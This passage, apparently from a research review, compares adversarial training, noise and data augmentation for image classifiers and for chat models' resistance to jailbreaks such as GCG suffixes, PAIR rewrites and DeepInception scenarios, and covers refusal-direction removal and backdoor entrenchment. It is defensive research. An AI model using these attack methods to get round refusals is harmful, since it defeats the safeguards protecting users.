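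Earlier researchers had found that training on random noise helped little with other kinds of image corruption. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got better results by tuning the amount of noise. They fine-tuned a pretrained ImageNet classifier, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is very heavy noise on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

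They also tried a restricted kind of search, training a small network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier while the classifier learned to withstand it. This generator had to treat every pixel independently, so it could change the distribution of noise values but couldn't produce a pattern aimed at one image. Its noise was still far more damaging than Gaussian noise, with a median length of 16.2 needed to change a label, compared with 39.0.

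The table leaves out the benchmark's noise corruptions, which would favour classifiers trained on noise.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% |
| Adversarial training against small pixel changes | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise, several levels | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, best single level | 47.1% |
| Learned worst-case noise | 47.7% |
| Random draws from the learned noise | 47.3% |
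| Learned worst-case noise, without older noise | 46.5% |

Tuned Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.8 points, and searching for the worst noise added only 0.6 more. Even that small gain seems to depend on variety. In the full worst-case method, 40% of the noisy images use noise from earlier stages of the generator, to keep the classifier robust to it. When Rusak and colleagues left out this older noise, the method did slightly worse than Gaussian noise. These gaps are too small to rank the noise methods with much confidence, but all the methods clearly beat ordinary training.

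Mixing several noise levels did worse than using the best single level. That isn't good evidence against variety, because the mixed levels ranged only from 0.08 to 0.38, and the best single level was higher than all of them.

### More kinds of alteration

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses varied image operations instead of noise. It makes three altered versions of a training image, each by applying up to three simple operations in a row, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. It then blends these versions with each other and with the original. An added loss term penalizes the classifier for giving different predictions on the original and two blended copies. The operations are random and exclude any that resemble the benchmark's corruptions, so this is data augmentation in the strict sense.

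Averaged over four network designs, the error rate on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% after ordinary training, 27.2% after adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training made classifiers less sensitive to corruption, which added about 10 points to their error rate, compared with about 24 points for ordinary classifiers. But they mislabelled 17.3% of uncorrupted images, against 5.4% for ordinary classifiers, and this cancelled most of the benefit. AugMix classifiers mislabelled only 5.1% of uncorrupted images.

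In an ablation on one of the networks, random sequences of operations alone cut the error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%, nearly two-thirds of the full method's improvement. Adding the consistency term lowered it to 14.7%, adding blending instead lowered it to 13.1%, and the complete method lowered it to 11.2%.

The same experiments compare random choice with optimized choice. AutoAugment, an earlier method, searches for the combinations of operations that most improve ordinary accuracy. With the same set of operations, its combinations gave an error rate of 23.9%, compared with 17.0% for random ones. On ImageNet-C, AutoAugment did better than random combinations, with a mean corruption error of 72.7 compared with 76.1, and AugMix did best at 68.4. This measure divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, so a score of 100 means the classifier did as badly as AlexNet. Random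 variety is therefore not always better than a search, though AutoAugment did not search for worst cases.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, introduced DeepAugment, which varies training photographs by passing them through image-compression and image-sharpening networks whose weights have been randomly damaged. Together with AugMix, it lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 53.6. A classifier adversarially trained for attacks of size 4/255 scored 94.0. The augmentations also helped with real blur, not just simulated blur. On 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, the error rate was 58.7% after ordinary training, 51.7% with the two augmentations and 71.6% after adversarial training.

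### A smaller search

Most of these comparisons used adversarial training designed for deliberate attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) objected in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier researchers had not adjusted the perturbation size for accidental damage. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual perturbation size of 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255. Large perturbations reduce accuracy on undamaged images, and accuracy on damaged images falls with it.

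Limiting the perturbation's length to 0.1 worked slightly better, at 83.4%. The benchmark's corruptions are roughly ten times that long, so they lie well outside the perturbation set. The min-max guarantee therefore cannot explain this success, just as it cannot explain why embedding-space training protected language models from rewritten prompts.

Kireev and colleagues also explain why training with a search for worst-case perturbations can generalize better than training with random noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has almost the same length every time. For a CIFAR-10 image and a standard deviation of 0.05, the length is nearly always within 0.1 of 2.77. A classifier trained only on such noisy images therefore gets examples from a thin shell around each original and none from inside it. They found that its loss was lowest near the training noise level and rose with more or less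 noise. The worst-case loss instead covers every perturbation up to the size limit.

Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this problem and raised accuracy with noise training from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than with adversarial training, but the comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions. Noise training greatly improved accuracy on noise corruptions but reduced it on weather and digital ones. Adversarial training improved accuracy in all four categories, although accuracy on fog and contrast changes fell under every method compared.

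AugMix still did better than either, with 88.6%. Kireev and colleagues then combined it with a search over activations at several layers, including activations that no real image might produce. Latent-space training in language models allows the same freedom. Alone, the search raised accuracy from 74.6% to 84.1%, removing 37% of the ordinary classifier's errors. Added to AugMix, it raised accuracy to 89.6%, removing only 9% of the remaining errors. The two methods evidently fix many of the same mistakes on these small images.

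The gains from the search and AugMix overlapped less on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The search added 1.3 points to ordinary training, bringing it to 48.8%, and 1.8 points to AugMix, bringing it to 61.1%. Tuned noise, with half the images left clean, reached 55.2%, far above the search alone.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C. Two entries share first place with 92.78% accuracy. One is an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, and the other combines augmentation with injected noise. A method that searches for harmful settings of image-altering networks, instead of choosing the settings at random, is close behind at 92.17%. Entries trained to resist small deliberate attacks mostly score between 76% and 88%. The entries use different networks, so small gaps mean little, and none is newer than 2022. Still, searching over a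 wide range of alterations seems to be about as good as sampling from such a range.

### Where altered copies stop helping

Augmentation can only add variation that its operations can produce. Rotating or recolouring a photograph of an American shopfront, for example, doesn't give it French architecture. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the type of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The error rate was 27.2% on new images from those countries and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix reduced the French figure to 55.4%, and three other augmentations slightly increased it.

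Adding photographs doesn't help much either when they don't resemble the test images. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images lowered the error rate there only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered it to 53.2%. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion Instagram images lowered its error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, whereas Instagram has many drawings and other artworks. The natural explanation is that the Instagram images covered more of the styles in ImageNet-R, although the Instagram set was also about a hundred times larger than the other pretraining set.

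ImageNet-A is closer to a collection of worst cases, because its makers selected natural photographs that a standard network gets wrong. The two augmentations raised that network's accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, and adversarial training lowered it to 1.7%. Pretraining on ten times as many real images helped most, raising accuracy to 11.4%.

### Rare groups in the training data

A dataset can include a group but have too few examples of it. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has 162,770 training images but only 1,387 of blond men. A classifier that learns to recognize blond hair can do well on average by associating it with women. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained such a classifier to 94.8% average accuracy, but its accuracy on its worst group was only 41.1%.

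They replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This has the same form as adversarial training, but the maximum is over a short list of groups instead of a vast set of perturbations. During training, the method gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

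With standard settings, the worst-case objective made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A large network can memorize the training set, which brings its loss close to zero in every group and leaves the objective almost nothing to penalize. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training before the network had memorized the images, worst-group accuracy reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training with early stopping. A worst-case objective therefore needs training losses that still indicate where the model will fail on new examples.

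A simpler change to the data can achieve much of this improvement. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, randomly discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained normally. They compared this with worst-group optimization, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced groups | Worst-group optimization |
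|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst group. Careful tuning alone raised ordinary training to 79.7% on CelebA, so much of the gap in the earlier experiment came from the settings. Balancing leaves 5,548 of the CelebA training images, about 3%, and only 224 of the Waterbirds images, but it still roughly matches worst-group optimization on three of the four datasets.

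In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, worst-group optimization clearly beats balancing the data only on MultiNLI, where it leads by nine points. In this dataset, words such as "never" often appear in sentences that contradict another sentence, but only about 7% of the training examples contain such words. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much useful data to remove a minor misleading pattern, whereas worst-group optimization can correct it more gently. The result matters here because MultiNLI is a language task, though it has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

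*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing group sizes can help a linear classifier when extreme examples are fairly common. Roughly, a large group contributes more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the decision boundary towards the small group.

Balancing only removes data, so it improves the proportion of examples in each group without adding coverage. Balancing and worst-group optimization also both need someone to know which groups matter. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, without group labels, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for balancing and 14.9 points for worst-group optimization.

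### Why robustness needs more examples

The number of training examples matters, as well as which ones a developer includes. The number matters more for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones, as in the two-cluster example of Schmidt and colleagues.

A numerical example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. At the centre of the "yes" cluster, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$, in a pattern that the classifier has to learn. The centre of the "no" cluster has the opposite pattern. Each number also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5, so any single number is nearly useless for classification. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, with the signs of the "no" examples reversed.

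After one example, the weights are the true pattern plus a lot of noise. The noise mostly cancels out, so new "yes" inputs score 10,000 on average, with a spread of about 2,600. The classifier makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 inputs.

If an attacker shifts each input number by 0.5, the score falls by half the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, about 20,000, and the classifier gets almost every input wrong. Noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because the attacker can shift each number in whichever direction lowers the score. Averaging ten training examples reduces this noise from 5 to about 1.6 per weight. The same attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, to roughly 2,500, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

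The number of examples needed grows with the square of the noise level. In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, the noise level grows with the fourth root of the dimension $d$, so its square grows with $\sqrt{d}$. If each input had a million numbers instead of 10,000, one example would still be enough for ordinary classification, but the robust classifier would need about ten times as many. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. This suggests that the shortage could be large, although 55 is not an estimate of how many times more photographs CIFAR-10 needs, because real images are not two noisy clusters.

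### Overfitting to attacked images

The effects of a data shortage also appear during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images but began to fall on new images partway through the run. They called this robust overfitting. Long training usually harms ordinary image classifiers much less.

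Developers can limit the damage by keeping the version of the classifier that does best on separate validation images. Rice and colleagues found that this simple step matched the gains of most newer adversarial training algorithms, and that other common remedies, including data augmentation, did not improve on it much when used alone.

Robust overfitting occurs even though the search finds new attacks against the current weights at every update. The loss on attacks found for the training images keeps falling while the data error grows. More search steps would strengthen the attacks on those images but wouldn't add new images.

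### Unlabelled and generated images

New photographs don't need human labels. In the two-cluster case, the classifier built from one labelled example could label nine more almost without error, and averaging all ten would produce a robust classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled data can close Schmidt and colleagues' gap this way. They then used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 more images and trained adversarially on these and CIFAR-10.

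*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) replaced the additional photographs with 100 million images from generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) used newer generators and fewer images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images.

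RobustBench lists their results for CIFAR-10 and attacks of size 8/255. The network column gives the number of layers and then a width factor.

| Entry | Network | Additional images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 34-20 | None | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
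| Wang and colleagues | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The networks also grew, so data can't explain the whole rise. Entries with the same network are fairer to compare. An earlier 70-16 network from Gowal and other colleagues reached 57.14% without additional images and 65.87% with additional real ones, close to the 66.10% with generated images. The training methods were not identical, but a gain of about nine points is too large to dismiss.

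The quality of the generated images seems to matter as well as the quantity. On the 70-16 network, Wang and colleagues scored 4.6 points higher than Gowal and colleagues with half as many generated images. On a smaller 28-10 network, they reached 67.31% with 20 million images, while Gowal and colleagues reached 63.38% with 100 million.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10. It lists Wang and colleagues first for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench gives the leading accuracy as 42.66%. The field has slowed down on CIFAR-10. The newest of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard dates from 2024.

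The ranking also takes into account attacks stronger than AutoAttack, the standard test. One competing entry, which modifies the leading network after training, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10% and moved it to second place. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, encourages outside researchers to submit such attacks because the standard evaluation can be unreliable for some defences.

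All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries depend on both generated images and adversarial training. The best entry with no additional images reaches 58.09%. The leaderboard's ordinary classifier correctly labels 94.78% of normal images but 0.0% under attack. This is good evidence that data and search correct different errors, at least for small pixel changes.

Gains from generated images are weaker evidence that broader coverage helps, because the generators imitate images the developers already had. They produce more cats and lorries like those in CIFAR-10, but no paintings or foggy scenes. The classifier gets more examples of the same kinds of image, which helps when it has overfitted to particular photographs.

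More data will probably not remove the remaining errors. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness will level off at around 90% as training grows, and estimate from a small test that human performance would level off there too. Some attacks within the 8/255 limit change what the picture shows, so the original label is no longer right.

### From pixels to wording

Small pixel changes have no exact counterpart in language. Changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, while translating the whole request changes every word but keeps its meaning. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar problem for natural changes to images. When the distance used to define attacks doesn't match the changes that occur in practice, researchers can't measure the worst case.

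The results on generated images and robust overfitting are most relevant to embedding perturbations, because these are the closest match to pixel changes. The results suggest that embedding-space training on a few hundred harmful requests might work a good deal better with more requests of the same kinds, even without new ways of disguising them.

Rewording a prompt is more like adding fog to an image or changing its artistic style, since it can change the input greatly while preserving its meaning. The success of AugMix is some reason to expect that training on varied paraphrases would help. But the corruption benchmarks measure average performance on corruptions that weren't chosen to make the model fail, whereas a person writing a jailbreak can pick whichever wording works best.

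Labels are also harder to preserve in text than in images. A rotated photograph of a dog needs no new label, but an automatic paraphrase of a harmful request may lose the part that made it harmful. A model trained to refuse such paraphrases will become more robust but will also learn to refuse harmless requests. A developer who wants to copy the gains from generated images therefore has to check whether each generated prompt is still harmful.

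## Language models when the search is removed or replaced by noise

A chat model trained without the search, only on harmful requests and refusals, usually stays vulnerable to optimized suffixes. Adding even a weak search to training removes most of that vulnerability. The search helps less consistently against rewritten requests and human-written jailbreaks, where refusal training alone sometimes provides much of the protection. Few experiments have tested random noise as a substitute for the search in language models, and they don't establish whether it could work.

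### Earlier language classifiers

Before chat models, researchers perturbed word embeddings mainly to make text classifiers more accurate. SMART and FreeLB, two methods from 2019, search for small embedding changes that alter a classifier's output, then train the classifier to keep its output stable under those changes. Xhonneux and colleagues note that SMART improved generalization, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered text.

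Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the search with random noise. Their method, R3F, matched or exceeded the accuracy of the search-based methods with much less computation. The search therefore seems to add little to ordinary accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether it adds resistance to attack. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) measured both, and found that adding altered text to the training set, or altering the text during training, made models more resistant to attack than perturbing embeddings, which improved generalization more.

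### Switching off the search

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the no-attack control on two small chat models, Google's Gemma 2B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. They used a preference objective that favours a fixed refusal over a harmful answer. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded with GCG suffixes.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28 (70%) | 10 (25%) |
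| Preference training without search | 27 (67.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Preference training with a ten-step search | 7 (17.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Preference training with a one-step search | 3 (7.5%) | Not tested |

A second objective without search did no better, at 28 and 9 requests. The control did raise Gemma's accuracy on two sets of science questions by about ten points, so the training was strong enough to affect the model.

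These results rule out the explanation that fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals produced the robustness to GCG. They don't rule out the coverage explanation, because both arms used the same narrow set of requests, and a wider set might have helped without any search. Preference training with the search also lowered PAIR's success on Gemma from 11 requests to 5, but the researchers tested the control only with GCG, so it is unclear how much of that drop came from the search.

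Other experiments gave more mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model with and without perturbations found by search in its embeddings and activations. Refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the search cut it to 0.9%, so most of the improvement came without the search. Against PAIR, however, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while adding the search lowered it to 3.3%.

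One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately varied their training data. They generated a pool of harmful requests, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group. That would fit the coverage view. But they also used a different model and judge from Xhonneux and colleagues, and they warn that their automatic judge may count many failed attacks as successes.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, started from the same Llama 3 model and found almost the opposite for GCG. GCG's success rate was 27.1% before refusal training on 5,000 harmful requests and 28.3% after. They also trained two other models and tested each on 400 requests.

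| Model | Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Training with embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Human-written jailbreaks | 72.9% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
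| Gemma 7B | GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 7B | PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Human-written jailbreaks | 26.2% | 9.9% | 9.4% |

Refusal training did very little against GCG on any of the three models. It stopped most human-written jailbreaks on Mistral and Gemma, where adding the search helped little. The results for PAIR were between these two, with the search roughly halving PAIR's success rate on Llama and Gemma but giving no improvement over refusal training on Mistral.

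Hu and colleagues' distinction between data-specific and model-specific attacks would broadly predict this. It is somewhat surprising that training on undisguised requests gave any protection against human-written disguises, and on Llama it gave none. The method in the last column also changes more than the search, because it trains the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training did both too, which might explain why it worked better against GCG, but so did Xhonneux and colleagues' control, which achieved nothing.

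### Noise of the same size

Casper and colleagues tested whether the direction of a perturbation matters by comparing changes to the activations found by search with random noise of the same length. Their results differ by task.

Researchers planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet image classifier, fine-tuned it on clean images, and tested it on the backdoors and on 18 held-out attacks. For any given loss of ordinary accuracy, the most robust checkpoint always came from the latent search.

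In text classification, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The model had to recognize descriptions of people being injured, including passages people had written to fool such a classifier. Latent search did best among versions that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness, but noise or embedding-space search did as well or better among versions that favored one over the other.

The evidence for the search was weakest in the text-generation experiments. Casper and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on a mixture of desirable and undesirable answers, then on desirable answers alone, and measured how much it forgot the undesirable ones. On one of two datasets, all the methods gave nearly the same trade-off. The researchers suggest that the desirable and undesirable answers in that dataset were too similar for any method to separate.

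In these same models, training with perturbations sometimes entrenched backdoors, whether the perturbations were random or found by search. Llama had learned to follow each of eight trigger keywords with a particular nonsense sentence, and the second round of training included none of the keywords. Since random noise could entrench the backdoors, worst-case optimization can't be the only cause. Ordinary fine-tuning might entrench a backdoor by itself, but Casper and colleagues had no run without perturbations to test this.

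The noise results are available only as plots, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge. The experiments also didn't test jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about them. As with image classifiers, noise of the same length as the change found by the search may fail where much larger noise would work.

### Much larger noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, used far larger noise. They rescale random numbers to the same mean and standard deviation as the activation they disturb, which makes the noise exactly as long as the activation. Xhonneux and colleagues limit their embedding changes to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, full-length noise typically moves the activation by about 1.6% of its length in any given direction. A searched change of 5% can lie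 entirely in the harmful direction, so it can still have about three times the effect.

Noise this large often breaks a model's refusals. Gu and colleagues added it at one layer at a time while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responded to 100 harmful requests. With noise at the most vulnerable layer, the model gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests. For 96% of them, there was at least one layer where noise produced a harmful answer. Choosing the direction with a gradient raised these figures to 82% and 99%. Noise therefore caused failures often enough for training to find them without a gradient.

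Gu and colleagues trained models to keep their original safe answers despite the noise, a method they call layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT). Training took only 20 steps. They then blended the new weights with the original ones to preserve accuracy on ordinary questions. The table gives the average success rate of noise at the most vulnerable layer and the layers on either side of it.

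| Model | Before LAPT | After LAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 29% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35% | 28% |

LAPT uses a kind of search, although the direction of its noise is random. Its training data contains only combinations of request and layer where the noise had already turned a safe answer into a harmful one, so the model's errors determine where to apply the noise. For the eight models Gu and colleagues used to build that data, roughly one in six attempts passed this filter.

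The experiments also included no model trained on the same requests and safe answers without noise, so some of the improvement may come from additional refusal training. The main test used the same kind of noise as the training. On two other sets of harmful requests, every model improved, but by very different amounts. On one set, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.75% to 15.71%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell only from 37.09% to 33.37%. The LAPT results are better evidence that training can make models tolerate large noise than that training with such noise protects them from jailbreaks.

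### Computing the perturbation directly

Yu and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that chat models represent whether to refuse largely along a single direction in their activations. Let $A$ be a set of harmful requests, $B$ a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ the activation at the last token of request $x$. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

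$$r=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x).$$

Removing the part of an activation that lies along $r$ makes the input to later layers for a harmful request more like that for a harmless one. Yu and colleagues found that four different attacks, including GCG and PAIR, shift activations in similar ways. When they restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This supports the idea that families of jailbreaks share structure, although Kirch and colleagues found important differences between attack methods in another model.

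Their training method, ReFAT, teaches a model to refuse even when this direction is missing. It removes the direction for half the harmful training examples. It recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Compared with ordinary refusal training, ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes and no additional backward passes, while the embedding search needs about eleven times as many of both.

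ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate to 13.3% on Llama, 16.6% on Mistral and 11.6% on Gemma, about the same as the embedding search. Against PAIR, it did better than the search on all three models, with attack success rates of 11.5%, 21.8% and 8.8%. The comparison with the search is less even than the one with plain refusal training, because Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings but kept the search's published defaults. ReFAT and plain refusal training share their data and objective and differ only in whether the refusal direction is removed. Over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement over plain refusal training, because both versions answered nearly the same share of harmless requests that sound risky.

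ReFAT is strong evidence that a model can become robust without a gradient search during training. It is weaker evidence against worst-case optimization, because the refusal direction is a strong perturbation that targets a known weakness, and ReFAT updates it as the model changes. Yu and colleagues argue that removing this direction approximates the worst case. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that it was usually among the most damaging when taken from the last few layers.

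That test is easy to pass. The worst of 99 random vectors has about 2.5 times the effect of a typical one, while the true worst case in a linear model with 4,096 dimensions has 64 times the effect. A vector could therefore have a larger effect than all 99 and reach only about 4% of the worst possible effect. The jailbreak results are better evidence that the direction is useful. A version of ReFAT that removes a random direction would show how much the choice of direction matters, but that comparison is missing.

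ReFAT's remaining failures also suggest that, even without a search, the range of perturbations depends on the range of the examples. Some GCG suffixes still worked when they made the model switch to another language or to very informal English. Yu and colleagues found little of either in the harmless requests they analyzed, and they recommend computing the refusal direction from more varied requests.

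### How latent training changes refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training mostly concentrated the model's decision to refuse rather than spreading it over many directions. They compared Llama 2 7B with versions trained on perturbations, found by search, to embeddings or activations, then measured how each model's activations differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

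The two most important directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in these differences in the original model, about 49% after embedding-space training, and about 74% after latent training. The second direction alone accounted for 5% of the variation in the original model and 20% after latent training.

Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction while it responded to 520 harmful requests. The model with embedding-space training still refused 38.1% of them, the original model 20.4% and the model with latent training 16.9%. The small difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Removing the latent-trained model's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other two models, which suggests that latent training makes the representation of refusal cleaner but not harder to disable.

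Yu and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. When they removed the refusal direction from Sheshadri and colleagues' latent-trained Llama 3 model, it gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests, not much below the original model's 53.3%. The rate for the model trained with ReFAT was 10.4%. That advantage is unsurprising, because ReFAT trains against this same attack, but the comparison shows that searching for a perturbation can miss a damaging direction that a simple average finds.

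Abbas and colleagues describe the latent perturbations as noise, although the training method searches for them. They didn't train a version on random noise, so we can't tell whether the search caused the change in representation. They also studied only one model, and removing a direction requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of a chat service don't have.

### How strong the search needs to be

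Under GCG, Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step version of Gemma failed on three of 40 requests and the ten-step version failed on seven, a difference too small to rank them. GCG takes many steps, so it would probably have exposed a collapse like the one in image classifiers. The one-step version lost 2.5 points on a general knowledge test, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step version.

An attack can also be weak because its adversarial suffix is short. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the suffixes in training need to be to protect against longer ones in use. They proved a result for a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear operations. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear prediction problem, followed by $M$ more that an attacker can alter by a limited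 amount, and the model has to solve a new example.

If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the test, and each example has $d$ features, the error under attack is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the lengths. It stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$, so if test attacks become four times as long, training attacks need to be only twice as long.

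The square root comes from how training shrinks the model's weights. When the altered part of the prompt is fairly short, the attack's contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the model's weights and with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Strong adversarial training makes the weights roughly proportional to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, so squaring them gives the fourth power of $M_{\text{train}}$ in the denominator.

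The model in the theorem thus becomes robust by reacting less to its prompt. A model that ignored the prompt and always predicted zero would be immune to the attack, and its error would be at most a quarter of Fu and colleagues' full bound, so the bound can't show that the trained model is still useful. Fu and colleagues also analyse training on an upper limit of the worst-case loss, because the exact maximum was too hard to solve for.

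Their experiments are better evidence about chat models than the theorem is. They trained five models of seven or eight billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens ($M_{\text{train}}$), then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens ($M_{\text{test}}$). Against GCG, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30%, even for 120-token attacks. For Vicuna 7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

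The square-root pattern was less reliable for suffix attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks almost never worked after training, so suffix length could make little difference. For two others, the pattern appeared on only some models. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

They also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes: PAIR and a method called DeepInception, which places the request inside a fictional scenario.

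| Suffix length in training | PAIR on Vicuna 7B | PAIR on Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepInception on Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% |

Longer suffixes helped against DeepInception up to 20 tokens, although the training contained no fictional scenarios. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, nearly all the benefit came from the shortest suffixes. Making them ten times longer gave the search more room but added no protection. Some of the benefit against PAIR may come from refusal training rather than the suffixes, because the first row is the original model, not one trained on the same requests and refusals without suffixes. On Yu and colleagues' Mistral model, refusal training alone cut PAIR's success rate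 from 69.7% to 43.4%.

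## Language models trained on more varied attack prompts

A developer can fine-tune a model on a fixed, varied set of attack prompts paired with safe answers, without searching for new attacks during training. This often works well and sometimes protects against ways of disguising a harmful request that the set doesn't contain. It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from variety, because the more varied sets are usually also larger, or contain prompts chosen because they beat a model.

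### One missing disguise

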